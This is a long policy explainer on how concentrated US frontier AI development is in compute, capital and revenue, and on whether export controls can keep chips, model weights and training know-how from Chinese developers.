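# The concentration of frontier AI in a few US companies and what it means for restricting Chinese access to know-how

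## Frontier models, know-how and export controls: the basic ideas

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current capability. These models write software, answer questions in science and law, and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, build them. The leading American ones are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their closest foreign rivals are Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) divides the world into two "producer states" (the United States and China) and everyone else.

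If a few US companies lead in building the strongest models, can the United States keep what they know from Chinese developers, and should it? The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, a July 2026 overview, describes how the restrictions widened from chips to chipmaking equipment, cloud computing and finally AI models. These are different kinds of things to restrict, and an engineer's experience is another. Arguments about "AI technology" tend to go wrong when they treat them all as the same.

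### How a developer makes a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Developers train the network by showing it examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly each time to reduce the errors. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

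The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts published in February 2026, describes the stages of building a model. Developers first collect data from across the internet, filter it, remove duplicates and convert it into a form the neural network can use. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of these examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not good at responding to what users want.

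Post-training turns the base model into something useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on worked examples, such as programming questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model towards answers that people prefer, using a second model trained to predict those preferences. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses tasks that a computer can mark. For example, the model writes a program, the computer tests it, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to a pass.

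The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that recent gains have come less from making models bigger and more from post-training and from letting a model work longer on each problem. Building a leading system from scratch still costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But the report describes post-training as highly labour-intensive and as needing only moderate amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Skill therefore matters a good deal in post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened.

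A developer can then release the model in one of two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through a chat window or a programming interface (API), so customers see only the model's answers. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

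### Five things that can cross a border

Suppose a start-up in Shanghai wants a strong coding model that can find and repair a fault in a large program. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a congressional commission on China, lists several things that Chinese actors might want to steal: model weights, the algorithms or tacit knowledge for training, chips, rented compute, and the answers that models give to ordinary customers. Getting each of these would leave the start-up in a different position.

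If the start-up owned its chips, it could train a model, serve customers and train a better-designed model the next year, and no foreign supplier could cut off its access. It would still need to know how to do these things. Chips are easier to control than files or ideas because they are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, but controlling them is still hard. Lohn estimates that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of controlled AI chips.

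Renting compute gives the start-up nearly the same thing without any chips entering China. The start-up signs a contract with a data centre in, say, Malaysia, sends its code and data over the internet and downloads the trained model. However, the data centre can end the contract and has some chance of finding out who the customer is. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US controls on commercial technology, acted against such arrangements in November 2026. It said that remote access through third countries could circumvent the existing limits on chips (BIS, 2026).

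Stolen weights would be the quickest route. If the start-up obtained the weight file of a leading American coding model, it could run the model at once and adapt it to its own customers without doing any research, though it would still need chips to serve them. But a year later the American developer would have a better model, and the start-up would have only partial clues about how to make one, since weights reveal only some of the methods used to produce them.

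The start-up also doesn't have to begin with an American model. Lohn notes that US companies have lost the lead in open models to Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights). Moonshot AI announced it in July 2026 and promised to release the weights within days. A theft would therefore add only the difference between the best closed model and the best open one.

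Model outputs are the answers a model gives. The start-up could send an American model thousands of programming problems, save the solutions and train its own model to imitate them. This is called distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher" model. It is a standard technique that developers routinely use on their own models. DeepSeek fine-tuned its DeepSeek-V3 model on the reasoning of its R1 model for a reported $10,000 or so, excluding pre-training. Some researchers have got strong results from as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

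Distillation needs a teacher model, so it cannot by itself make the student better than the best existing model, but it does help followers catch up faster. It is also hard to police, because the start-up would be using the service much as any customer does. Lohn considers it uncertain whether US laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage forbid it. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) warned against attributing Chinese AI progress to distillation alone, since other factors, including real innovation by Chinese engineers, matter at least as much.

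The last item is know-how, meaning what a developer must know to build a model and cannot buy. For a coding model, it would include which code to train on and in what proportions, how to write tests that the model cannot pass by cheating, what settings keep a long training run stable, and which promising ideas have already failed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares the theft of such knowledge with the theft of weights. Stolen weights let the thief use one model, whereas stolen know-how lets the thief build models and benefits each new generation of them. The study gives the example of RLHF. An outsider that obtained the technique before it was published would have had no product to sell, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

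Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a start-up whose methods were two years out of date would need about eight times as much compute as one with current methods. Know-how can therefore make up for some shortage of chips, but it cannot replace them, because a training recipe is of little use to a company without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out.

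Training data is an example of how closely these inputs depend on each other. A 2026 article in Lawfare attributes the weakness of China's own market in training data to a shortage of compute and institutional knowledge. Companies that produce such data now use frontier models to write examples and grade other models' attempts. If our start-up cannot do this well at home, the outputs of American models become more attractive to it.

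### Written and tacit know-how

Know-how can be explicit, meaning it is written on paper or in files, or tacit, meaning it exists only in people. The distinction is older than AI, and its best-known application to a sensitive technology concerns nuclear weapons. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols". Anyone can copy such knowledge and send it on. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be.

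*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent, in an article about the same research, that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and no younger generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", even though the physics would remain in textbooks.

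An AI engineer's tacit knowledge might include the ability to tell from the first days of a training run that it will fail, or to suspect that a sudden jump in test scores comes from a flaw in the tests. This knowledge is hard to steal because there is no file to take. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper, describes how people acquire it by working alongside someone more experienced, whose time then becomes the bottleneck. People usually need some of this experience before they can use written instructions. Lohn makes the same point about the machines that print the most advanced chips. Even with stolen designs, a thief would find such a machine very difficult to build, and keeping it running takes decades of experience.

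Tacit knowledge is also hard to regulate because it moves when people move. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can protect specific information but do not stop engineers from taking their general skills to the next job. It also cites research showing that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied as undergraduates in China. A government that can ban chip sales has no comparable way to make engineers forget what they know, and restricting whom companies may hire risks driving away people whose skill the American lead depends on.

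Written know-how can leak easily. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some of the most important ideas in AI, including the attention mechanism of the transformer (the network design behind most current models), are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that foreign spies were mainly after algorithmic knowledge, which may amount to a few lines of code, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*.

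The comparison with nuclear weapons probably overstates how much of AI know-how is tacit. Bomb designers had to master metals and explosives, while AI engineers work almost entirely in software and leave a record in code, logs and messages. The tacit share is also shrinking. Lohn warns that companies are now recording their staff's experience digitally so that AI agents can use it, and those files can be stolen like any others.

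### Export controls and their vocabulary

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends a particular item to a particular country or customer, or for a particular use. The government may refuse the licence or attach conditions to it. In the United States, BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses.

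"Export" has a wider meaning here than in everyday speech. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, it covers sending an item out of the country in any manner, including by email. It also covers a release inside the United States. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a Chinese citizen on a work visa, it has made a "deemed export" to China. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, the rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalised citizens, so many Chinese-born researchers in American laboratories fall outside it. A similar rule on "deemed re-exports" covers a foreign company that passes controlled American technology to an employee from a third country.

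These regulations do not cover published material. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology and software that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction. Sharing a training method from a freely available research paper therefore needs no licence. The exclusion also matters for open-weight models, because anyone may download them.

BIS can act faster by sending a named company an "is informed" letter than by writing a general rule. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes the letter as a private notice of an unacceptable risk that puts the recipient under a licence requirement. Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) stresses that such letters bind individual companies and not an industry. The public may hear of the requirement only from the company. In April 2025, the government told the chip designers Nvidia and AMD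 that they needed licences to sell certain chips to China, and the news came out through their filings to investors, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported.

These tools suit some of the five transfers better than others. A chip crosses a border and has a seller who can apply for a licence. Rented compute involves no shipment to China, so the November 2026 rule restricts the export of the chips that supply it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also removed the general export classification for model weights, five months after the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to seek licences before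 giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Tacit know-how is transferred without a shipment, and it is often impossible to identify when the transfer happened.

### Four positions

People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do. Some would deny Chinese developers chips, models and know-how. Others would focus on chips and stop trying to contain ideas. Critics of both approaches argue that restrictions are self-defeating, for instance because they push Chinese laboratories towards the more efficient methods described in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. A fourth group thinks the race itself is the greater danger, and would slow it while sharing knowledge about safety. Much of the dispute is about how secret the know-how still is, how much Chinese models owe to American ones, how far they lag behind, and what the law can control.

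## How concentrated frontier AI development is

Saying that a few US companies dominate frontier AI can mean that they own most of the chips, attract most of the investment, earn most of the revenue, or are the only ones able to train a strong model. In late 2026 US companies still have most of the chips, investment and revenue, but several Chinese companies can now train very large models too. This difference matters for restricting know-how, because the US can only withhold what Chinese companies do not already know.

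### Who owns the chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These companies are called hyperscalers because of the scale of their data centres. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the top US hyperscalers, and their share has fallen.

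There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch estimates how many Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon have supplied, mostly from what these companies tell investors about their revenue. It then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch compares the peak speed of each with that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Google's TPUv7, for example, is rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 "H100 equivalents". A chip's actual speed depends on the task, and Epoch warns that this may matter for Huawei, which has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of rated computing power.

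The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling probably adds little. The world total was about 20 million H100 equivalents, of which roughly 1 million were counted as Chinese. Epoch cites an estimate by researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers brought over 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Another 100,000 H100s would raise the Chinese share by half a percentage point. Renting could matter more, but Epoch has no figure for it. Its method credits compute to whoever owns the chips, so a Malaysian data centre serving only Chinese customers would not count as Chinese.

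Epoch AI's own totals also vary with which chips it counts. The figure of 20 million covers chips that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. New chips take weeks or months to install, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number running at about 16 million if the delay was three months, or 12 million if it was six. Epoch AI also notes that people only sometimes count Oracle as a hyperscaler, and leaving it out lowers the hyperscalers' share. None of these differences is nearly large enough to close the gap between the American and Chinese totals.

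Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated, and most of it happens outside the United States. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. US companies therefore depend on a foreign manufacturer for the AI chips they own.

### Who uses the chips

Companies that train frontier models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave estimates for the five US developers with the most compute. The owners in the last column come from Epoch's accompanying documentation.

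| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
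| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI alone probably used more compute than all Chinese companies owned. The estimates have wide ranges because only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time. It gave that capacity as electrical power, which Epoch converts into chips. For Anthropic, Epoch relies largely on an OpenAI memo to investors about its rival, and allows for possible bias in the memo. Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their chips between their AI labs and the rest of their business.

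In May 2026 Epoch estimated that these five developers used less than half of the world's AI compute. The September figures mostly support that. They add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, which is 31 per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 and 38 per cent of the 16 million that Epoch thinks were running. The share reaches about half only if the chips took six months to install.

Much of the remaining compute serves ordinary customers. Google says about half its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses large models to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Smaller developers also rent compute, as do other companies that run open-weight models. Much of the world's AI compute is therefore available to rent, which explains why BIS turned to remote access in November 2026.

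Frontier developers hold a growing share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, faster than the world total. In a deliberately simple illustration by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the total and their compute grows a third faster than the world's, which gives them about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch doubts that this trend can continue, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

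A direct comparison with Chinese laboratories isn't yet possible. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only US developers so far, because Epoch's researchers know the American industry better.

### What the backers give and get

Hyperscalers have often both supplied the chips that developers rent and provided the money to pay for them. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a report on three such partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. In return for money and computing power, the cloud companies got shares or a claim on revenue, some rights to be consulted, and access to the developers' technology and sensitive business information. The developers also had to spend much of the money on their backers' cloud services. FTC staff worried that these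 terms would make it hard for a developer to change supplier and leave rival developers short of chips and engineers.

The deals have since become much larger and, in OpenAI's case, less exclusive. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* sets out the terms the two companies agreed in April 2026. Microsoft remains the main cloud partner, and OpenAI's products normally appear on its cloud first, but OpenAI may now sell them through any provider. Microsoft's licence to the intellectual property in OpenAI's models and products lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, as eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* explains. These payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress.

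OpenAI and its supplier Microsoft depend on each other, so Microsoft would also suffer if OpenAI stopped growing. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reported from Microsoft's annual filing that the company recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, describes an analysis that traced about 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

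The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 disclosed the company's financial ties to Amazon and Google (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Amazon held 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent. Together they had invested about $51 billion, including $10 billion that Google added at the listing. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. The two companies will therefore receive more than four times what they invested, on top of any gain on their shares.

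Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. Such sales brought in about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Through them, the cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and terms while selling competing models. The prospectus describes the partners as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" and warns that they may put their own need for chips ahead of Anthropic's.

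Amazon and Google have influence over Anthropic because it needs their chips and their customers, but they do not control it in the usual sense. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company issues non-voting shares mainly to business partners, while a single special share gives its founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters.

Other suppliers have made similar deals. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic also rents all of one SpaceXAI data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and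 part of another, for up to $15 billion a year in total. It therefore rents compute from several companies whose models compete with its own.

Google's and Meta's laboratories can draw on their parent companies' chips and profits, although Meta has also signed large deals since late 2025 to rent compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Meta's laboratory has to compete for chips with the company's advertising business, and Google's with its cloud customers.

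The ties between frontier developers and cloud companies both help and hinder a government that wants to restrict access. A rule that binds five hyperscalers covers most of the world's AI compute and the cloud services through which many customers use frontier models. But a frontier developer's technology no longer stays within one company. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology, and cloud companies run other developers' models on their own machines, so secrets could leak from more places.

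### Who pays and who earns

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into AI in China, according to Stanford's survey (Lynch, *Inside the AI Index*, 2026). California alone received $218 billion of the US total (The Next Web, *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap*, 2026).

The ratio probably exaggerates the American advantage in capital, because the Chinese state also invests through "guidance funds", which are meant to earn a return while serving government priorities. Lynch cites an estimate that these funds put $912 billion into all industries between 2000 and 2023, an average of about $38 billion a year. The true ratio is uncertain, but even if China had spent that much on AI alone in 2025, in addition to the private money, US private investment would still have been more than five times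 China's combined total.

Individual AI companies now spend on the scale of countries. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and the facilities behind it between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, not far short of all private AI investment in China in 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as showing $141 billion raised before the listing and future compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. Epoch AI also identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data-centre plans, and investors arranged much of it before the company's revenue rose sharply.

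Revenue is at least as concentrated. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $105 billion a year in August 2026. That is more than half of the generative AI market, as estimated by the technology newsletter Exponential View. Every other company that mainly develops models, including the Chinese ones, was earning less than $1 billion a year when last measured, in late 2025 or 2026. In October, Epoch found that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10 per cent as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, using a broader count that includes indirect revenue from AI through cloud services and advertising.

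These figures make Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI because the two companies count cloud sales differently. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Growth may also be slowing. International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* (2026) described a report in December that OpenAI's annual revenue rate had stalled below its target.

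Chinese developers have many users but have found it harder to charge them. ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, had 172 million monthly users by December 2025, according to Caixin Global (2025). Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million yuan. Several Chinese start-ups had already given up developing their own general-purpose models.

Low revenue matters because revenue pays for chips. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that compute cost Anthropic, Z.ai and the Chinese developer MiniMax more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined. You and Bye describe a loop in which better models earn more money, which buys more compute, which produces better models. But a model that earns its developer almost nothing could still be worth a lot to Chinese industry. The U.S.-China Economic and Security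 Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that free Chinese models let factories and logistics companies adopt AI cheaply.

### Who can train a strong model

China was much further behind in 2022. *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* (Liu and Han, 2025) describes the model Zhipu released that August, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as China's first self-developed large language model. At the time, almost no one outside the United States used RLHF, the technique that made ChatGPT helpful, at large scale. The main exception was DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, and the best-known published work came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

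Stanford's *AI Index* counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Industry produced 91.6 per cent of the world total, and universities on their own produced one model. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. The index's list of 20 organisations includes six American companies, with 48 models between them, and eight Chinese companies, with 28.

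The counts cover more than frontier models. Epoch's staff choose models by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for being widely cited. The *AI Index* assigns a model to a country if at least one author works at an institution there, so the same model can count for more than one country. Comparisons over time are especially risky. The Next Web reported that China's total had doubled from 15 the year before, but the *AI Index* shows fewer new models than in 2024 in every major region. This is probably because Epoch keeps adding older models to its database, so a figure from last year's edition can't be compared with one from this year's.

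The individual Chinese companies are better evidence that the skill has spread. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models, and Epoch AI lists its Qwen3 Max at 1 trillion parameters. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has Doubao and a large cloud business. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became known worldwide in early 2025 for its V3 and R1 models, and Fortune (2026) reported in April that developers were eagerly waiting for the next version. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University, and its GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber skills in October 2026. MiniMax, Baidu and Ant Group also trained notable models in 2025.

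The biggest surprise was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), many observers, including Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for at least another six months. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

This was possible even though Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, partly because a single training run needs a small fraction of a country's chips. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, a model it released in November 2025. An H100 is rated at just under 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit calculations a second. If the chips reached a third of that speed in practice, 10,000 of them could do the work in about a week. That many H100s is about 1 per cent of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Kimi K3 is larger and probably needed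 more compute, but the same reasoning applies. Better methods also reduce the compute each new model needs.

The American advantage in chips also lets companies serve more customers and try more ideas. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and Epoch estimates that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The American advantage is still growing. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, roughly twice what all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

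Chinese developers already know how to train a strong model, so restrictions can no longer keep the basic method from them. But they lack the compute to test as many ideas as their American rivals, which makes the results of American experiments, including the failures, more valuable to them.

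## The case for denying Chinese developers know-how, models and chips

Supporters of denial see the American lead as a temporary opportunity, because the United States may have little left to withhold if it waits. They argue that Chinese companies, which own little of the world's AI compute, stay close partly by using American chips abroad and copying American models. Cutting off both now could put the United States well ahead as it enters the most important years of AI development.

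The case has four premises:

1. A few US companies hold what matters most.
2. The government can get those companies to hold it closely.
3. Denial slows Chinese developers by a useful amount.
4. The gain outweighs the cost.

The case depends on all four. Guarding a method does little good if Chinese engineers can work it out themselves, and a delay of a few weeks would hardly justify driving away customers and researchers.

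### Early versions of the argument

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AI could match human experts by about 2027. In the short run he worried more about the theft of methods than of model weights. American laboratories were then working out the techniques that would lead to such systems, and he thought those techniques could be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. Unless security improved greatly, he expected the key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He wanted data centres cut off from the internet, staff strictly vetted and researchers given secure rooms. He also wanted the government to help, because he doubted any company could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service alone.

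Aschenbrenner cited a 1940 case in which the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Withholding one result may therefore have held back the whole German programme. But secrecy helped so much only because the Germans did not correct their mistake, and a rival that keeps running its own experiments will often find its errors.

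*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, borrowed the idea of non-proliferation from nuclear policy. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, protect model weights from theft and ensure that developers build in safeguards. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mainly wanted to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, a goal they thought China would share. They also warned that a country trying to monopolise superintelligence would give its rivals a reason to sabotage its projects. Many of their measures can also be used to deny AI to China, but their strategy as a whole does not support shutting China out.

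### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, made the case in *2028*. The paper starts from the expectation that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that greatly changes economies and the balance of power, will have arrived by 2028. It describes two ways the world might look.

In the first scenario, US models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. When a US lab releases a model with a major new ability in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Much of the world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese AI companies sell mainly to a small group of autocracies. The United States and its allies use the lead to fix weaknesses in their computer networks and set international rules. They can also bargain with Beijing over AI safety from a position of strength.

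In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's government has pushed industry and the armed forces to adopt them quickly, so it benefits more even though its models are slightly weaker. Chinese military hackers have got further into critical infrastructure around the world. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries, offering models that are cheap and good enough.

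Chinese chipmakers are weak in both scenarios. The difference is whether Chinese laboratories can still get American chips, by smuggling them, renting them abroad or buying them under looser rules, and whether they can still train on the outputs of American models. Anthropic therefore presents the outcome as largely a decision for American policymakers, and asks them for three things:

- Close the gaps in chip controls, including smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement.
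- Restrict access to models and deter distillation, for example by making clear in law that "distillation attacks" are illegal and by helping companies share information about them.
- Promote exports of American AI, so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese systems.

Anthropic says only that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible", and gives no calculation for the figure. Presenting only two scenarios also makes American policy look more decisive than it might be. The US government could tighten every rule and Chinese developers could still be close behind because their own methods had improved. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, for reasons that bear on the third premise.

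### What the United States and its allies hold

The boldest claim about Chinese dependence is in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China. The US House of Representatives set up the committee to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The report concludes that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without four things from outside: chipmaking equipment, restricted US chips rented through third countries, high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need), and capabilities taken from American models.

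US frontier developers hold only the last of these. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Dutch company ASML, and most of the memory comes from South Korea. The premise is therefore strongest for a group of allied countries acting together, so the Select Committee wants the US government to seek matching restrictions from its allies before acting alone.

Supporters of denial disagree about Chinese talent. Mahmood (2026), testifying for the America First Policy Institute, listed talent among China's weaknesses, along with capital and semiconductors. Anthropic calls the talent in Chinese laboratories world-class, and the Select Committee says Beijing has some of the best AI engineers anywhere. The disagreement matters most for know-how, because good engineers can rediscover a method that nobody will sell them. American companies can also withhold only the know-how that is still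 secret.

### Whether companies can keep it

Having so few companies makes access easier to restrict, because a government that wants better security at the frontier has to deal with perhaps five laboratories and their cloud suppliers. Supporters can also point to the restriction on ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest features on chips. The first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government in 2019 to keep the machines out of China, and that restriction has held. According to the Select Committee, China still cannot make chips of the 5-nanometre generation at scale.

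Know-how is harder to control than an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which is enormous and has a single maker, because a training method can fit in a few files. In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He had taken more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. The Select Committee describes this as the first US conviction for economic espionage involving AI. Prosecutors can punish such theft, but in this case they did so after he had copied the files.

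Distillation is even harder to stop, because the company itself sends out the answers that others train on. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls companies' own defences necessary but insufficient and argues for government help. Whether that would be enough depends on how know-how spreads in practice and what the law can forbid.

### How denial would slow Chinese developers

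Anthropic argues that more efficient methods multiply the value of compute rather than replace it, in response to critics of chip controls who often say that scarcity will push Chinese laboratories to invent such methods. Finding better methods also takes many experiments that use chips, so the laboratory with more chips finds more improvements. As AI models do more of the research, the laboratory with the best model and the most chips should extend its lead faster. Chip controls could also weaken distillation, because a company needs a lot of compute to train on what it has copied.

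Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Some recent evidence points to delays. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said that better American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new rule on remote access to chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

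These accounts come from anonymous sources, and the Moonshot figure is a forecast that assumes a complete cut-off. The same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models with two or three trillion. If that is right, the compute shortage that delayed Z.ai's largest model has also pushed the company to build more efficient models, as the critics predicted.

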